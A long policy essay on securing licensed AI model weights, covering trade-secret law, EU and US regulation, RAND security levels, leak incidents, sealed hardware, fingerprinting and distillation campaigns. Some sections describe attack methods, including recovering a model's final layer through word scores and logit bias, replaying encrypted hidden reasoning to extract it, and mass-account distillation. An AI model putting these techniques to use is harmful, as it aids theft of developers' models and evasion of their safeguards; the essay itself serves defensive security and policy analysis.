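A developer can share secret weights with a licensee without losing trade secret protection if it takes reasonable precautions. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses had given drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers under confidentiality agreements, but had not always collected them afterwards. A lower court decided that the company had been too careless to keep its trade secret protection. The appeals court sent the case to trial because what counts as reasonable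 depends on the costs and benefits of the precautions, which vary from case to case.

A developer that gives secret weights to ten companies without a confidentiality term may lose the right to sue someone who later steals them, so it has good reason to require licensees to control access, keep records and delete the files when the licence ends. A court would probably expect more security for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train than for a small model that a rival could easily reproduce.

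The Act gives the licensee much less reason to be careful. A licensee that deliberately passes the weights to a competitor has probably misappropriated them. But if it leaves a server unprotected and an intruder copies the files, the developer's claim under trade-secret law is mainly against the intruder. The developer would normally need a security term in the contract to recover its losses from the licensee.

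### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the European market.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how providers can comply with Article 55. Under Commitment 6, providers define which attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and outside groups not working for a state, and adopt protections to match. They also report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, on how far their measures follow standards or other guidance, such as RAND's security levels for model weights. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of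 Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary, so providers may comply in another way. Black Forest Labs, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. NVIDIA and Moonshot AI are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once its parameters are publicly available for download or the provider has securely deleted them. It also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that people can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, as with published weights, but the exemption does not specify which capabilities to compare. It is unclear whether a developer would still have to guard a model that is worse than the best public one at most tasks but better at finding flaws in software.

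The commitment still applies when a developer licenses a model privately. If a developer supplies a secret model to five banks, the parameters are not publicly available, so the developer must still keep the risk of theft acceptable. That would be hard without requiring the banks to protect their copies. A gated download is harder to classify, because anyone may apply for the files but not everyone will get them.

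The Code covers jailbreaks separately, and the duty to guard against them continues after publication. Providers commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust against jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. One of the Code's examples is offering tools that others can use to reduce the risks. A developer might therefore publish a guard model with its weights, but the Code would not oblige anyone who downloaded the weights to run the guard model.

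Article 55 and the Code do not apply to a licensee that only runs a model. A licensee that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties. The Commission suggests in its guidelines that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a large model on its own records will use far less than that.

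Other parts of the AI Act do apply to licensees. For instance, a company that uses a licensed model to build a tool for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system. Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave, which should cover some jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that EU governments have delayed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to the misuse of AI agents, and that the Code requires much more. But the Code is addressed to model developers, which leaves a gap for licensees.

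### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The developer can choose its own measures, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to follow them.

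The word "unreleased" limits the duty in much the same way as Commitment 6. A developer does not need to describe how it guards weights it has published. It is less clear whether weights it has licensed privately to three hospitals still count as unreleased. Even if they do, the duty belongs to the developer, and the hospitals have none under this law.

Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, including theft of a frontier model's weights, but only if the theft results in death or injury. Developers would struggle to report a theft from a licensee's server unless the licensee told them about it, so they have a reason to require prompt notice in the licence.

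New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version with its own definitions, but later amendments brought it close to California's law. Both laws apply to large developers, but New York requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither law covers an ordinary licensee, whether it has downloaded a public model or received a secret one under contract.

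### Federal law and section 1513

The United States has no general federal law that requires private companies to protect model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have restricted transfers abroad of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The department announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* describes the order's purpose as speeding up the use of AI in cyber defence. An executive order directs federal agencies, so it would not by itself set a security standard for a private licensee.

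The U.S. Congress has gone further for companies that supply the military. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework explicitly includes model weights and covers theft, tampering, insider threats and the supply chain. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military command.

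Section 1513 is the clearest case of a weight-security law that can apply to a licensee. It covers any company with a defence contract to develop, deploy, store or host one of these systems, whether or not it trained the model. If a contractor runs a licensed language model for the Navy, its copy of the weights could come under the framework. The framework would not apply to the contractor's work running the same model for a bank.

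The section has no exemption for published weights, but it requires security to be proportional to the risk of theft or tampering. This is sensible for an open model, since the main concern would be tampering with the copy the Navy relied on.

Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of stronger security against how much it would slow AI development. The department must adapt the requirements to what each contractor does, so a company that only stores a model need not follow rules written for one that trains it. Where feasible, the framework should build on NIST's publications and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's existing scheme for checking contractors' security.

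A neighbouring provision, section 1512, requires a department-wide policy for securing AI, as Lawfare notes. According to the Washington Examiner, the section also gave the department until 31 August 2026 to report to Congress on its current practices and their gaps.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing its framework, although the Secretary had to update Congress on progress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) described the framework in January as still to come. The section also directs the Secretary to add the requirements to the department's purchasing rules or take similar action. Until the Secretary does so, the section does not require contractors to protect any weights.

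## Protecting the weight files from theft and leaks

Published licences and most weight-security laws let licensees decide how to guard the files. A licensor worried about theft therefore has to choose controls and put them in the contract. The American research organisation RAND (2024) offers a detailed list of controls. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and proposed defences against five classes of attacker.

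RAND's list is meant for secret weights, which can include a licensee's private derivative of a public model.

### From download to deletion

An attacker who has stolen a password from one of the customer's employees could log in to the licensor's website and download the weight files in the customer's name. The licensor can make this harder by allowing only named people to download the files and requiring them to log in with both a password and a hardware key (a small device that plugs into the computer). The files should travel over an encrypted connection and go straight to a server, since employees sometimes lose laptops.

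Intruders often reach stored weight files through software flaws that the maker has already fixed. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The fix had been available for more than two years. A licensee should therefore install updates promptly. It should also encrypt the weights and keep the decryption keys in a separate system that releases them only to approved accounts, so that an intruder who copies only the encrypted files gets nothing useful. An intruder who takes over an approved account can still get the keys, so the licensee needs to keep such accounts few and log each one's activity where nobody can edit the record.

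Disk encryption doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the server decrypts them and loads them into accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Anyone who controls the machine may then be able to read the weights from its memory, and malicious code in the software that runs the model may be able to do the same. In December 2022, for instance, an attacker compromised a package used by PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. The licensee can reduce this risk by using dedicated machines, running as little outside code as possible, and regularly comparing the software with an approved copy.

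Backups create more files to steal, often in places with weaker protection. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023. A licensee rarely needs to back up the original weights, because it can download them again from the licensor. A fine-tuned derivative is harder to replace, so its backup needs the same encryption and access limits as the working copy.

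When the licence ends, a company that has lost track of its copies of the weights can't honestly certify that it has deleted them all. Companies should therefore keep a list of copies from the first day. If every copy is encrypted, a company can also destroy the keys, which makes any forgotten copies unreadable.

Employees need access at several of these steps, and some may abuse it. The licensee can require two people to approve any copying of the full weights, so that one dishonest or careless employee can't copy them alone. It can also run background checks on employees with access and train others to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. An outside firm that maintains the servers may have as much access as the licensee's own staff,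 so it should meet the same standards.

### RAND's security levels

RAND sorts these controls into five security levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with more than a password; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; separate storage for keys; outside security tests |
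| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few copies; no direct reading of the weights; staff screening |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outbound data built into the hardware; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks; eight independent layers |

To build the levels, RAND asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. The attacks range from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a licensee that isn't trying to keep out states can ignore those. But it can't make up for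 a gap in one area by spending more in another, since a better firewall, for example, doesn't protect against a bribed technician.

At SL2, anyone who works directly with the weights must authenticate with a hardware key, and do so again after a short period, such as 60 seconds. The company searches its network for unauthorised copies and installs security updates on production systems within 21 days. An outside firm tries to break in before the company treats the system as secure, and a qualified team is available day and night to respond to a breach.

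SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 does cover them, mainly by preventing even authorised staff from opening the files. RAND gives three ways for staff to work with the model instead. They can use software that returns only the model's answers or the results needed for fine-tuning. They can run their own code on a server that releases data very slowly. Or they can work freely in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

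These rules would frustrate many licensees. Popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so a company that licensed a model to adapt it might have to rebuild its tools. SL3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, which would be about one in eight people at a hospital with 200 employees.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a licensor would do better to copy particular measures into the contract than to write "SL3", which the parties could interpret differently.

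### How long a stolen file takes to leave

A large model's size gives it some protection, because its weights are slow to steal over a restricted connection. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone can download that model, but copying a secret one of the same size would take about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and 144 days at 1 megabit per second.

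| File | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 144 days |
| 35 GB (70 billion weights at half a byte each) | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 3 days |
| 4 GB | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 9 hours |

A licensee can impose a limit like this where the machines that hold the weights connect to other networks. A chatbot can often work under a low limit because text is compact. If 1,000 people receive answers at once, each at 50 word fragments a second and about four bytes per fragment, the text comes to 1.6 megabits a second before technical overhead. A service that generates images or video needs far more bandwidth, which makes stolen weights easier to hide in its traffic.

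The limit is most useful if someone is watching for unusual traffic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun restricting outbound data in this way, as one of more than 100 security controls. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

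A limit of one megabit a second may still be too high. Where staff can run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting the data released each year to less than 1% of the weights' size. For a 1.56 TB file, that is 15.6 GB a year, or about 4,000 bits a second. RAND also advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, since a compressed copy or part of the model may be good enough. At one megabit a second, stealing a tenth would take 14 days instead of 144. Kimi K3 already uses only about four and a half bits per weight, so a thief would probably have to leave out much of the model to shrink it that far. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some found extremely useful and others thought ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

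Limiting outgoing traffic does little to protect small models. To keep leaks of a 4 GB model below 1% of the file a year, a licensee would have to restrict output to about ten bits a second, little more than one letter a second, so it would have to rely on controlling who can reach the file. A thief with physical access can also bypass the network, since a portable drive can hold even the 1.56 TB file. Customers can still copy a model's abilities through its answers, and no practical traffic limit prevents this because the service has to send answers to work.

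### Leaks through customers and contractors

In late January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Someone shared a link on the message board 4chan the same day, and people noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. By then somebody had produced an uncompressed version. Mensch seems not to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files, and left a comment suggesting that the poster consider giving credit.

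Defences against outside hackers would probably have made little difference, because the leak came from someone inside the customer's organisation. A traffic limit would have needed to be very strict for a model of this size. It would have been more useful to let the customer's staff run the model without being able to copy it, or to require a colleague's approval for each copy.

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization, but nobody has reported that they obtained its files. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because it was unusually good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how members of a private chat group reached it on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach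 Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group got in with the contractor's credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup, and then had the model build simple websites.

The group guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Since nobody is known to have copied the weights, Anthropic could still cut off the group by closing accounts or moving the model. Mistral could not cut off access this way once its files were public.

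A duty that covered only the weight files would not have applied to the Mythos incident. The licensee should also have to protect the accounts people use to access the model, including those it gives to contractors. Keeping a web address secret is much weaker protection than checking who is requesting access. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable.

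### What level to ask of a licensee

A company that runs a public model unchanged only needs to check its copy for tampering. If it fine-tunes the model and keeps the result private, the right security level depends on what the fine-tuning added. SL1 is probably enough for a model trained to write in a retailer's house style, but one trained on patient records should have at least SL2.

A university that holds gated research weights could reasonably follow SL1 and a ban on sharing, unless the model is dangerous. Hundreds of other institutions may hold the same files, and a thief can target the least careful one. Strict controls at one university would therefore achieve little unless the licensor required them of every institution.

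For a company with a secret commercial model, SL2 plus a few of SL3's insider controls would be a sensible standard. The company would keep a short list of people who can copy the weights, check their backgrounds, require a second person's approval for copying, and limit outbound traffic. This would address leaks like Miqu at much lower cost than all of SL3, since the company wouldn't need a security team of two dozen.

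Meeting all of SL3 makes sense when the model would help criminals do serious harm, or when it cost so much to train that professional thieves would try hard to steal it. SL3 allows no third-party service to access the weights, which taken literally would rule out licensing such a model. Since RAND lists on-premises deployment by a separate organisation among the settings it considered, it is sensible to treat the licensee as part of the protected system and apply the ban to everyone else. A small company that needs the model but can't meet SL3 could use it through a cloud host that can.

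If a developer expects a state to try to steal the weights, it should probably not hand them over. In 2024, RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide the isolation SL4 requires, and it considered SL5 impossible at the time.

It would be odd to expect more of a licensee than of the developer. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on SL5, informally estimated in the May 2025 talk *Security* that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some far behind. Developers have had a year and a half to improve since then, but the estimate still suggests that few ordinary companies could reach SL3 quickly.

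### Weights on a partner's machines

Developers face a version of this problem when they run their models in other companies' data centres. Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties security requirements to a model's abilities, and has revised it many times. In May 2025, the policy committed Anthropic to strong protection for its more dangerous models against criminals, terrorists and corporate espionage teams, among others. Anthropic had to document how a model would meet the standard even on a partner's machines. But a revision that month excluded "sophisticated insiders" from this commitment, defined as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

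Habryka, a critic writing on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Claude runs in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, and an executive at one of those companies could in theory send a team to the machines to take the weights. One Anthropic employee replied that the same protections applied in every cloud. Another replied that such an attack was outside the policy's scope, because "insiders" included people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka had taken the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. The second employee disputed that estimate but agreed to push for clearer wording.

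Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would attempt a theft within a year. Even that may be too high, given what a company would lose if it were caught. The dispute over wording matters more for licensing. If a licence requires protection against "outsiders" but not "insiders", the licensor and licensee need to agree on whether a cloud provider's technicians are insiders, and whether its executives are.

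Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its current safety roadmap, updated in October, it still aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It is unclear from that phrase alone whether a partner's executive counts as an attacker. The update added goals for the physical security of data centres, which Anthropic says matters more as it builds its own. Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

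### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing is meant to let a licensee run a model without being able to read its weights. The licensor sends the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key. When the licensee's machine starts, a protected area of the processor creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which can decrypt that message and never leaves the chip. The processor also calculates a short string of characters, called a hash, from the software it has loaded. The hash changes if anyone alters that software.

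The processor then signs the hash and the public key with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation. The licensor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches the approved software. If both checks pass, the licensor encrypts the weights' key with the machine's public key and sends it. Only the protected area can decrypt this key and use it to decrypt the weights, and the processor encrypts whatever it writes to ordinary memory. With a large model, the accelerators need similar protection and must also prove their identity.

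Attestation identifies the software but does not make it safe. RAND says the approved program should output only the model's answers. If the program included a debugging tool that could print the weights, the licensee could read them even though the program passed every check.

The licensor can also use the key to control how long the model runs. If the machine needs a new attestation every day, the licensor can refuse the key once the licence has ended or if the licensee is running an outdated version. This works badly at sites with no outside connection, such as some military installations. They would need keys that last longer, and the licensor couldn't stop the model until those keys expired.

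Sealed hardware protects well against a remote intruder or an employee who knows the administrator's password. It is much weaker against a licensee that owns the machine and can open the case and work on it undisturbed for weeks. RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet protect against physical attacks. In 2025, academic researchers bypassed the encryption on several widely used server processors by placing small, inexpensive devices between the processors and their memory chips. Some of them also recovered keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could forge a statement that a machine was running approved software, and the licensor might then send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine.

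A licensor can reduce this risk by keeping ownership of the machine, placing it in an independent data centre, or fitting sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the case. The licence can also require the licensee to allow inspections and report any tampering. But for a customer the licensor doesn't trust, hosting the model elsewhere would be safer. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most for AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The respondents evidently thought both still needed a lot of work.

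Disguising the weights with software alone is not a good way to protect them. A scheme called TaylorMLP replaces some of a model's weights with numbers from a mathematical approximation, so that people can run the model without seeing the originals, though more slowly. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered the original weights from the released version. Some cryptographic methods offer much stronger guarantees by calculating on data that stays encrypted, but they are orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally, too slow to be practical for large language models.

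### Marking each copy

A licensor can also give each licensee a slightly different copy, so that it can tell whose copy has leaked. The simplest mark is an identifier in the file, like the one Google puts in each copy of AlphaFold 3's weights. A thief who knows about it may be able to remove it by saving the weights in another format. A fingerprint is harder to remove because it is part of the model itself. The licensor might make tiny changes to many of the weights, or train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret question. With the second method, the licensor can test a suspicious chatbot by asking the question, without seeing its files.

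A fingerprint in the weights survives ordinary copying. Yang and colleagues report that existing methods have also survived fine-tuning in experiments where people weren't trying to remove the mark. They found no strong guarantees against an attacker who adapts to the method. For example, two dishonest licensees could compare their copies, find the weights that differ and average them. A licensor might therefore use several kinds of mark and keep the details secret.

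Watermarks are useful mainly because they may discourage a licensee from sharing the weight files and give the licensor evidence if the licensee shares them anyway. They do not stop a leak. Mistral had watermarked the model that became Miqu, and people could still download and run it. Mensch's public explanation did not make clear whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer.

A fingerprint usually identifies the company whose copy leaked, not the person responsible. If ten employees can reach the same copy, the fingerprint can't show which of them published it or whether an intruder stole it, but the licensee's access logs might. Stolen weights may not appear in public until months after the theft, so a licensor that relies on fingerprints should require licensees to keep those logs long enough to investigate.

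## Copying a model through its answers

Customers can copy a model even if the licensee keeps its weight files perfectly secure, because every answer reveals something about the model. The bigger threat to most licensees is that someone can use ordinary answers to train an imitation. Access to unusually detailed output may also allow someone to recover some of the weights.

### Recovering weights from word scores

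A language model's probabilities for the next word fragment come from scores, one for each fragment in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector. One version of LLaMA had 32,000 fragments but only 4,096 hidden numbers. The model's final layer is a table of weights, W, that turns the hidden vector, h, into the scores, s:

s = W × h

A tiny model might have two hidden numbers, a and b, and score three fragments as a, b and a + b. One prompt might give the scores 1, 2 and 3, and another 4, 1 and 5. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so someone who saw only the scores could work out that they come from just two numbers.

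With a real model, the attacker sends thousands of random prompts and checks whether each new list of scores is a combination of earlier lists. Every new list will be a combination once the attacker has as many independent lists as the hidden vector has numbers, so counting the independent lists gives the vector's size. The attacker can also recover the final layer from these lists, but with its columns mixed together in a way the attacker can't undo.

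Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried this on OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five most likely fragments, but its "logit bias" setting let customers raise the score of any fragment. The researchers raised the scores of four fragments at a time until they appeared in the top five beside the fragment that normally ranked first, subtracted the boost, and moved on to the next four. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, a complete list of scores takes 25,000 queries.

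Researchers recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The models' hidden sizes, meaning the number of values in each hidden vector, were 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the hidden sizes of two GPT-3.5 models, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those sizes and asked them not to publish the numbers. They estimated that extracting the final layers of the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

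OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had recovered only one layer, which would be about 2% of the weights in the smallest LLaMA model. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently. In August 2026, other researchers reported an attack that recovered models' hidden reasoning text rather than more of their weights.

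### Training an imitation

Distillation trains a new model on the original's answers, so the copier never learns the original weights, and the new model can have a completely different design. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a stronger model. A copier can ask it to write out its reasoning step by step or remove errors from training data. The copier can also ask it to grade the new model's attempts at a problem, and such requests don't look much like copying.

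Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do it with permission. It is hard to say how much unauthorised distillation helps a rival because, as CNAS points out, a proper test would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS cites limited measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks. A licensee's product may be easier to copy than a general-purpose model, since a rival that wants a customer-service assistant for one industry needs good answers to a fairly narrow range of questions.

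The imitation is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns. If the model can help with something dangerous, the copying may also harm people who have never dealt with the licensor or the licensee.

### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

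Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion word fragments. It compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion that DeepSeek used in one stage of training its R1 model. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, its share would be about 1.4 to 3.6 billion fragments, which is substantial but smaller than the 6.4 billion used for R1.

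*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of the "largest known distillation attack" on Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave more detail in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to a news report carried by the radio station WDEZ, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

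The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a different method. OpenAI's models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and the company sends it encrypted to the customer's software so that the software can return it with the next request. Without breaking the encryption, the attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July and closed one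 of the routes that had allowed encrypted reasoning to be reused this way.

In July, Moonshot AI denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers who defended the company that month pointed to a lack of evidence. OpenAI later linked the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. The Chinese government has also rejected the American accusations. Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the developers hold the logs. Reports of similar patterns from several companies make large-scale copying likely, but they are weaker evidence of how much copying contributed to any particular model.

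| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, reported in February | 24,000 | 16 million | 670 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, May to July | 3,500 | 151 million | 43,000 | WDEZ |
| Moonshot AI, a ten-day period | 5,380 | 300,000 | 56 | Tom's Hardware |
| Extraction of OpenAI's hidden reasoning, July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 | Tom's Hardware |

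The averages are rough, but they differ so much that no single limit per account would have caught all four campaigns.

### What a licensee can do

A licensee that serves the model may be the only company able to notice copying. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS says Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with the developer.

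The easiest measure is to withhold word scores and the logit bias setting from customers who don't need them. Word scores also help with distillation, since they show which other words the model rated as likely. Some honest customers do need these features, for example to limit answers to "yes" or "no". Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers block chosen words instead, or barring the use of both features in one request, since their attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. A licensee should also keep any hidden reasoning on its own servers where it can. None of these measures prevents distillation from ordinary answers.

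Rate limits slow distillation. If a rival needs a million answers and each account can make 500 requests a day, 20 accounts would take 100 days and 200 accounts would take ten. A limit that low could also stop an insurer from summarising its backlog of claims, so customers need a way to raise it.

Checking who customers are makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which copiers had exploited most often. A licensee could let anyone try the service at a low volume, then verify a company's identity before raising its limit. This would spare most small customers the delay and loss of privacy. But verification doesn't help when the account is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies have bought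 logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts.

The licensee can also look for accounts that work together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the agencies' advisory, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordination between accounts. Anthropic also found shared payment methods and thousands of variations on one prompt aimed at the same ability.

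Honest customers can produce most of these patterns. A translation company may send similar prompts day and night, and a software firm testing a new product may go from no requests to its maximum in an hour. Moonshot AI reportedly relayed its requests in the ten-day period from its own customers, so many of them may have been ordinary.

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest customers if copying is rare. Suppose 10 of a licensee's 10,000 customers are copying the model, and the licensee's detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 honest customers along with the nine copiers. A person should therefore review the evidence before the licensee closes an account.

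The agencies go further and suggest giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This might work for a developer that is very sure of its evidence. It would be bad to require it of licensees, because a wrongly flagged hospital could rely on the worse answers without knowing. Slowing the account down and asking the customer to explain how it uses the model would be safer.

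Closing accounts has a limited effect on its own. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Sharing reports between hosts can help, because a copier that spreads its requests over several hosts shows each one only a fragment. Urwin (2026) reports in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April to work together against distillation. A licensee could give the developer network addresses, times and a description of the prompt pattern without handing over customers' conversations, but it would need to make sure its own privacy promises allow even that.

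Licensors have no official standard to copy into a contract yet. Under a bill introduced in Congress in October, NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would consult companies including those that deploy or license AI systems, so licensees could have a say in the standards.

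### When there is nothing to protect

A duty to prevent extraction achieves nothing when a licensee runs a public model unchanged, because anyone who wants to copy the model can download it and generate answers without an account or a rate limit. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot AI distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for download, so no host could have prevented that distillation by monitoring its customers.

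The duty also serves no purpose if the licence lets everyone distil the model, as the MIT License does. If a licence forbids distillation but the weights are public, the developer may still have a legal claim against the copier, particularly under terms like AlphaGenome's that treat an imitation as a derivative. Making licensees police their customers would add little, since a copier willing to break the licence can download the model and distil it in private.

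As with theft, a private model built from a public one can still need protection. For example, if a law firm has fine-tuned a public model on 20 years of its own contracts, a rival could use the fine-tuned model's answers to copy what the firm added.

### Is distillation theft?

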